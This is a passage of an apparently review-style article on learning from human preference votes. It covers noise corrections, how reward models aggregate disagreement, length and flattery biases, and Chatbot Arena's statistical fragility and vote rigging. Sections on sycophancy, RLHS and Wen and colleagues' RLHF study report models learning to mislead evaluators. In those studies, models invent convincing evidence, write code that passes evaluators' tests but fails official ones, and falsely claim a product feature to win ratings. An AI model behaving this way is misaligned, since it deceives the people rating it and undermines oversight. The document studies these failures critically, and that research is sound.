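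They also estimate that 20% to 40% of the preferences developers use are noisy, a range that later work often repeats. They count a preference as noisy if it differs from a reference such as an expert's choice, so the estimate includes the expert's mistakes and honest differences of taste. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27% of the time. If two people are equally careful, an error rate of 16% each could produce that much disagreement without any difference in taste.

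### Can training correct for the errors?

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a known flip rate into the training loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a different correction. If L is the score lead of the answer that the label calls better, their loss is

−ln[(exp(L) + a) / (exp(L) + 1)], where a = f / (1 − f).

With no noise, a is zero and this is the ordinary reward model loss, which grows without limit as the model's prediction moves further from the label. With f = 20%, the new loss can never exceed 1.39, so a few badly wrong labels can't dominate training. For DPO, the lead comes from the language model's own probabilities, as before, and the method is called UDPO.

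Wang and colleagues reversed labels in a collection of helpful dialogues and tuned a model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-5 then compared the tuned model's answers with those of the starting model:

| Labels reversed | DPO won | Provably Robust DPO won | UDPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |

When Wang and colleagues instead used a reward model for best-of-20 selection, their loss function helped much less, raising the win rate from 69.7% to 72.6% with 40% of labels reversed. This makes sense because best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, which in theory uniform label errors don't change.

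Other tests are less encouraging. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40% of labels lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. The accuracy of a robust version, Dr. DPO, fell almost as far, from 66.2% to 58.8%. *CompassDPO* (2026) also found that earlier robust losses slowed the decline but still performed noticeably worse at high flip rates. These experiments reversed labels uniformly, whereas people probably make more mistakes on difficult comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, and reports better accuracy than ordinary DPO on data with such errors.

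A correction for noise can also erase a real minority. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and 80% prefer A, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. The formula then estimates the true share as (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6, or 100%, and the trained model treats A as everyone's choice. Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too much noise is safe, but their proof requires that everyone truly prefers the same answer. The win rates don't test this risk, since a single judge can't show whether a minority got what it wanted.

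Reversing labels that conflict with a model's predictions also risks overwriting the votes of people with unusual taste. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in a dialogue collection on this basis, and the win rate after DPO rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. When it reversed 20% of the labels on summaries, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced.

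### What a single reward model does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that a paragraph about the grant takes 1 point of value from each of 80 wealthy students and gives 20 points to each of 20 low-income students. Including the paragraph adds 320 points overall, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

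A reward model would score the answer without the paragraph 1.39 higher than the answer with it. If the starting model included the paragraph half the time, tuning with a penalty weight of β = 0.5 would reduce this to about 6%. The votes would be the same if the low-income students gained only half a point each, so a reward model trained on them can't reflect how much those students care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving extreme preferences full weight could be dangerous, since a small group could then dictate the result.

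With more than two answers, pooling people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count if data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can fit any scores.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

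| Answer | Votes won against each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, yet B gets the highest reward. If the developer had not generated C, A would have won. The result therefore depends on which other answers people compared, even if nobody wants those answers. Here the Borda count arguably gives a good result, since nobody ranks B last.

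Voters can also gain by lying under this rule. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Voters could exploit this reliably only if they knew or guessed how others would vote.

### Who votes?

Most users don't vote on most answers, as BlenderBot's low rating rate showed. A developer can learn from such figures how often people vote, but not how voters differ from users who don't vote.

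A gap of a few percentage points in turnout can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's 10,000 users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, but 1% of the first group votes and 5% of the second does. Short answers get 70 votes and long ones get 150, so long answers win with 68% of the vote. With ten times as many users and the same voting rates, the percentages would be the same. By contrast, a random sample of 200 users who all replied would usually give a figure within about six points of the true 70%.

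Very active users can have a similar effect. Pick-a-Pic's users made 152 choices each on average. The site initially limited each person to 1,000 interactions and raised the limit over time, so one very active user could contribute as many choices as hundreds of casual visitors. PickScore gives less weight to heavily used prompts, but this only partly solves the problem because one person can use many different prompts.

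### Alternatives to one pooled score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree. In the training data, raters had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% in models trained on one half alone, so the mixture was visible in the data.

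The ranges can also support more cautious choices. On prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce something harmful, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring answers by the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers did not tune a chatbot with these scores. The method still learns from comparisons, so it would not show how much the grant matters to low-income students.

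Another approach is to model groups separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts raters into clusters whose members tend to agree, trains on each cluster's labels and takes a vote among the clusters. Small and large clusters count equally, which protects minorities but may give too much influence to a few careless raters whose labels happen to match. The method applies to subjective labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive. Generating answers is harder because one reply has to serve the user who asked.

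A personal reward model doesn't require users to agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reward model a user's stored memories as well as the question and answers. In a test of 291 comparisons, it correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. All users shared the same weights, so the model adapts to a user's circumstances more than to individual taste. Users didn't reliably prefer personalised answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer written with their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%. When the instructions called for more personalisation, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

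Some developers replace human raters with a model because its labels are more consistent. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated assistants' answers. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with their average better than a typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32 on a chance-corrected scale). But a judge that always gives the majority view will look reliable even if it never reflects the minority's view. If 80% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree only 68% of the time.

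Bridging methods instead reward agreement between groups that usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, displays a user's correction to a post only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. Suppose that 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another. Answer A is approved by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while answer B is approved by 60% of each. A wins the overall vote by 66% to 60%, but a rule that scores each answer by its approval in whichever group likes it less chooses B, by 60% to 10%.

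Bridging protects a minority only when an acceptable compromise exists. In the Pell Grant example, each version of the answer has one group's approval but not the other's, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The chatbot would do better to find out whether the student needs financial aid. Bridging can also favour vague answers that offend nobody, or reject an accurate answer because one group dislikes it.

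## Do people vote for what is true, or for what pleases them?

An answer that every group approves of can still be wrong. A person voting on a chatbot's answer sees at once how long, fluent and friendly it is, but checking whether it is true takes time and sometimes expert knowledge. Voters may therefore favour qualities that are easy to see, much as people picking between portraits favour attractive faces.

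### Longer answers

People's preference for longer answers seems to vary a lot between collections of judgements. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940, a difference of less than 2%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge answers, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very long rejected answers could bring the averages close together even if people usually chose the longer answer.

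Longer answers often contain more useful information, so neither figure shows that length itself wins votes. For the same reason, a bias toward length is hard to correct. Suppose each extra 100 words raises an answer's reward by 0.3, with 0.2 from useful detail and 0.1 from length alone. A developer who subtracts 0.3 per 100 words removes the bias but also all credit for the detail, so a complete answer gets the same reward as one that leaves out a step.

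*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections often go too far and give poor results. It studied length on school mathematics problems, because a model can make a correct solution much longer (477 words on average) without changing the result. The aim was to build a reward model that never scores a wrong answer higher just because it is longer.

Tuning can turn a preference for longer answers into a serious fault. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and others tuned a model with a reward model fitted to Stack Exchange upvotes. The tuned model's answers became longer and worse.

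### Confident and polished wording

Confident wording can also win approval for flawed answers, and Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence. A person's confidence is often a useful clue to whether they are right, because most of us hedge when we are unsure. But confidence is a poor clue to a chatbot's accuracy if the chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

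Some of the reward for polished but empty answers comes from the reward model rather than the voters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models when one of two answers had more jargon, vaguer statements, more structure or more flattery. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon or vaguer statements more often than people did, and their choices were closest to people's when the answers differed in structure.

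Language models acting as judges differed from people most on flattery. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, one of these judges, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured longer answers by 11 percentage points more than people did, although two smaller models favoured them slightly less. Developers who replace human raters with a model may make these biases worse.

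### Agreement with the user's own view

Early evidence that people's choices reward agreement came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

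probability that people prefer A = σ(a₁f₁ + … + a₂₃f₂₃),

where each f is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each a is a weight that shows how much people valued the feature.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

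A six-point bias is small, but tuning can magnify it. Suppose people prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, and the starting model gives both equally often. Under the tuning formula from the first section, a penalty weight of β = 0.5 raises the agreeable answer's share to 62%, and a weight of β = 0.1 raises it to 92%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what people choose when agreement and truth conflict. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that persuasively agreed with it. Each persuasive answer was the one scored highest by a reward model out of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

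The reward model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the false one for 95% of all the misconceptions. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs, and those people might have been less willing to choose the correction.

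A larger study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of human votes. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user is often the right response. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether each user's claim was valid and rate how strongly each answer agreed with it. On 299 test examples, the model matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

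They applied the grader to three collections. One was HH-RLHF. Another was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own messages. The last was Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

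| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A developer would want people to prefer agreement on valid facts, but the 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is worrying. It fits the suggestion in Interconnects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. But the collections also differ in their models, topics and instructions, and some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so a gap could easily be off by ten points.

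Sycophancy also has sources other than votes. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training had contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to study how flattering advice affects the person who receives it. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be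 in the wrong, and read a single reply.

Participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. After the live chats, those who had received endorsing replies were 13% more inclined to use the model again, felt 25% more strongly that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger for imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

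The same dispute can produce opposite verdicts. Strangers on Reddit, who had nothing at stake, blamed the person in the dilemma, but people who imagined being that person gave higher ratings to a reply that took their side. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings resemble a thumbs-up or thumbs-down more than a choice between two answers.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in ratings came from flattery raising them and how much from disapproval lowering them. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions soon after they read the advice, so the results don't show whether flattery damaged relationships months later. They also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which suggests that flattering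 replies are common.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters who want the truth can still reward a wrong answer if they don't notice the error. Wen and colleagues tested whether tuning makes such errors harder to notice. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

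The researchers tuned the question-answering model with two different reward models. For programs, the reward was for passing two easy tests, which resembled the tests that students wrote. People then evaluated answers from before and after tuning:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
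| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second experiment, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after tuning, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as much time as before, so they had not become careless. The tuned model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Programs written after tuning were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that students usually looked for.

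This study became a standard example of models learning to mislead people, but its question-answering results are doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still get a high reward for a persuasive argument.

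Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas the original experiment found no gain. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between the two experiments.

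Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with people, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers would have been unusually convincing. Wen's team told Chandna's team that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable condition to study, but Wen's original paper did not mention it. The question-answering experiments are best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor the reward model has enough information to find the right answer.

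The programming result seems more solid. The program cut off some problems here too, but only about a third. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. They don't dispute the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already led deployed models to mislead people.

### Voting before the outcome is known

A person usually votes before acting on an answer, so the vote reflects how useful they expect it to be. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish this expected benefit from the benefit the person actually gets. The problem for training is that the answer itself affects the expectation. A simplified formula shows the incentive:

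immediate rating = actual benefit + false hope.

Suppose that a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none, so its chatbot can't recommend a suitable one. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper leaves with nothing and may give it a mediocre rating. If it falsely says that one of the televisions has an 8K screen, the shopper buys it and gives a high rating before discovering the truth at home, so training on the immediate ratings would reward the lie.

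To test this, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For one version, it chose between them straight after deciding whether to buy. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. Then 200 people used the finished assistants in a simulated shop and rated them from 1 to 5, once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

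| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

On the benefit scale, an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. The two assistants would have seemed equally good from the first row alone. The effect also carried over to other tasks. Training on outcomes raised the average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate choices left it about the same (0.43).

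In training, the outcomes came from a simulation, because letting real people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful. A simulation can be wrong, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims, so the training doesn't reward exaggeration.

This works well when a purchase either meets a stated need or doesn't. Advice about leaving a job would be much harder to judge, because the outcome may take years to appear and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is hard to judge for the same reasons.

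### Checking the answer

Developers can also help raters find errors before they vote. The students in Wen's programming experiment had good tools, but the tuned model still misled them because it had learned to pass the kind of tests they wrote. One of its faulty programs passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. Tools are therefore more useful if they catch errors that the training reward misses. A second model can also criticise an answer or argue the other side, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors.

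Automatic checks can avoid the problem when a correct answer is available. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit when they told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and selected the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect fact-checker would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases in which none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

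An easier remedy is to add a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scores it. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the reward model's selections became less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking a collection of votes for the kinds of claim where people reward unwarranted agreement, then changing the balance of examples before training, but they did not train a model to test this.

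### Where votes and quality agree

Votes can improve accuracy when the voter or reward model has the information needed to recognise a good answer. The rise from 49% to 72% in the repeated experiment is good evidence of this, because the researchers checked the answers against a key. The reward model was trained on people's general preferences, but it guided the model towards correct answers once it was given the story. Even the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy when Sharma and colleagues used it for best-of-n selection, though other forms increased during reinforcement learning.

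Early studies of preference tuning, including the one on InstructGPT, also found that people rated the tuned models' answers more highly. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, since the same biases can affect the ratings used for training and testing. But it is direct evidence of what people like, which is most of what matters for many requests. Someone who asks for a birthday poem or a more cheerful version of an email is the best judge of whether the result pleases them.

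A friendly style doesn't have to distort judgement either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content. Endorsing participants' actions significantly affected whether they thought they were right and whether they wanted to repair the relationship, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. A chatbot could therefore kindly tell someone that they owe a friend an apology. Training for warmth may still have side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others in which models trained to be warmer became less accurate and more sycophantic.

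## How few votes can change a ranking or a model?

Voters' taste for long or agreeable answers also affects public rankings of chatbots. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers started in 2023 and a company called Arena now runs. Arena says it has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes. Even with that many votes, a handful can change the order of two models that are nearly tied. When votes are used to train a model, a few hundred may be enough to change it if they concern a subject nobody else has voted on.

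### From votes to ratings

An Arena user types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer anonymously. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, then learns which models wrote the answers. Arena ignores votes cast after the names appear, which keeps people from choosing a model just because its brand is famous. It draws a new pair of models after each vote.

The site first used chess-style Elo ratings, which change after every contest. It later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so that their order no longer matters. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena still converts the results to the Elo scale, on which

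chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)),

where the lead is A's rating minus B's. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 0.75 and the chance is 1/1.75, or 57%. A lead that looks large on the leaderboard can therefore mean that users prefer the other model's answer more than 40% of the time.

Each rating also has a margin of error. For a model that wins about half of its battles against opponents with well-established ratings, the 95% margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and 7 after 10,000. Two models whose ratings differ by 5 points may therefore be equally good, even though one is ranked above the other.

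Voters' shared preferences for a particular style also affect the ratings. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the leaderboard, introduced a correction for the length of an answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each of these features:

chance that A beats B = σ( r(A) − r(B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + … ).

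The program estimates the weights, such as c₁, together with the ratings, so a model gets less credit for wins that its formatting would explain. On hard prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first with a version of ChatGPT and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third. Like other corrections for length, it may also remove credit for useful detail, and it does not correct for the preference for agreement.

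### Choosing a model by its rating

Developers use Arena to choose between versions of a model before release and to advertise the result. They can submit unreleased models under codenames, and Arena shares the scores with them privately. An anonymous image model that appeared on 12 August 2025 quickly collected more votes than any model before it, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). Google released the model two weeks later. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models, so voters can influence both which version a company releases and how it trains the next one.

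The version of a model that scores best isn't always the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard. Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately and promised to update its rules.

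### Private tests and selective publication

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned.

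This gives an advantage to a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score, even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose a company submits ten copies of one model and each collects 1,000 votes. Random error will typically put each score about 11 points too high or too low, and the best of the ten will on average be 17 points too high. With 27 copies, the best will on average be about 22 points too high.

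Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since about a quarter of such pairs would differ by at least this much. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that could publish only the higher score would benefit from this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

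The two sides disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation's results inconsistently. In one place they gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Luck alone could plausibly produce that gain, since the rough formula above gives 14. An extra 11 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to 51.6%.

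Arena also pointed out that the advantage from luck disappears as users cast fresh votes on the released model, while the advantage from choosing a version that voters really prefer remains. Arena regards choosing this way as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Users do gain if the chosen version won by being more accurate, but if it won by being more agreeable, the company has selected for sycophancy, even without training on any votes.

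### Who gets the data?

Large companies also received more of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data through its models' battles and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

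Arena also disputed the figure of about 9% for open models and put the correct share at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the researchers' own total is 38.6%.

To find out whether such data helps a developer, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge:

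| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena objected that no people had voted in this experiment. The results therefore don't show how many rating points a model would gain from the data on the real leaderboard. They do suggest that Arena's prompts help a model answer the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. Some of these questions recur, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

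Retiring old models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had practically stopped showing to users, although it had listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare models that were never paired if they were paired with the same other models, but it assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early would get little credit for it. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift between tasks, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final ranking.

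### What changed in the rules

Arena denied having a secret policy that favoured large companies. Its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine models in the first months of 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include that statement and also address the luck in private tests. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that gets an early listing must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score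 off the leaderboard. Arena has also published its ranking code and a list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither change. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and only Arena's capacity limits how many they can test.

Arena now typically gives all public models the same chance of appearing in a battle, with some adjustments. The April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra battles for new and leading models among these adjustments. Arena reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the ratings, but a model that appears more often still collects more prompts.

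### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how many votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. Because trying every combination would take far too long, their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models and removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead. It then recalculates all the ratings exactly to check that the order has changed, so any fragile ranking it finds is real, though it may miss others.

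In a public collection of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (about 0.003%) was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. The researchers applied the same test to other rankings, including one based on basketball results:

| Ranking | Who or what decided each contest | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
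|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final scores | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

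The result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied. Both removed votes were surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and surprising results affect a rating more than expected ones. Even so, for a model with 5,000 votes against opponents of mixed strength, removing a loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning would raise its rating by only about 0.17 points. Removing two such votes can therefore reverse a lead of about a third of a point, which corresponds to winning 50.05% of battles instead of 50%.

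The finding is not evidence of fraud. GPT-5.1 judged the two votes unusual, but some users may sincerely have preferred the weaker model's answer. The method only looks for influential votes, regardless of who cast them. Removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to change the leader. Rankings that aren't based on votes can also be fragile, as the basketball results show.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions. But its ranking was nearly as stable when a language model judged the answers, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them.

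Readers can avoid most of the problem by treating nearly equal models as tied. Arena encourages this by also reporting ranks based on margins of error, which it estimates by recalculating the ratings on many random samples of the votes. A few votes can still change these ranks. In some arenas, removing a small share of votes made a sole leader share first place, but this overstates the change because the models' ratings hardly moved.

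### Dishonest votes

Someone who wants to promote a model can add votes instead of removing them. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. They had warned Arena in September 2024 and ran the experiment offline to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard.

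Where many models have similar scores, gaining a point or two can move a model up the ranking. False votes have more effect when a model has few honest ones. Fifty false wins would add about 17 points to the rating of a model that has won half of 1,000 battles, but less than 0.2 points if it has won half of 100,000. New models have fewer votes, so they are the easiest to push up the ranking, and they also attract the most publicity.

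Arena looks for unusual voting patterns and automated accounts, and it discards votes on answers that reveal a model's identity. Another 2025 study, co-written by some of Chatbot Arena's creators, proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting malicious votes. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. Their simulation could not reproduce all the checks on the live site, so changing a ranking there may take many more votes. Arena's public rules don't include figures on how many dishonest votes its checks catch.

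Careless votes can also change ranks. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Systematic preferences, such as the one for attractive faces in image rankings, are harder to detect because each vote is sincere.

### False claims from a few hundred votes

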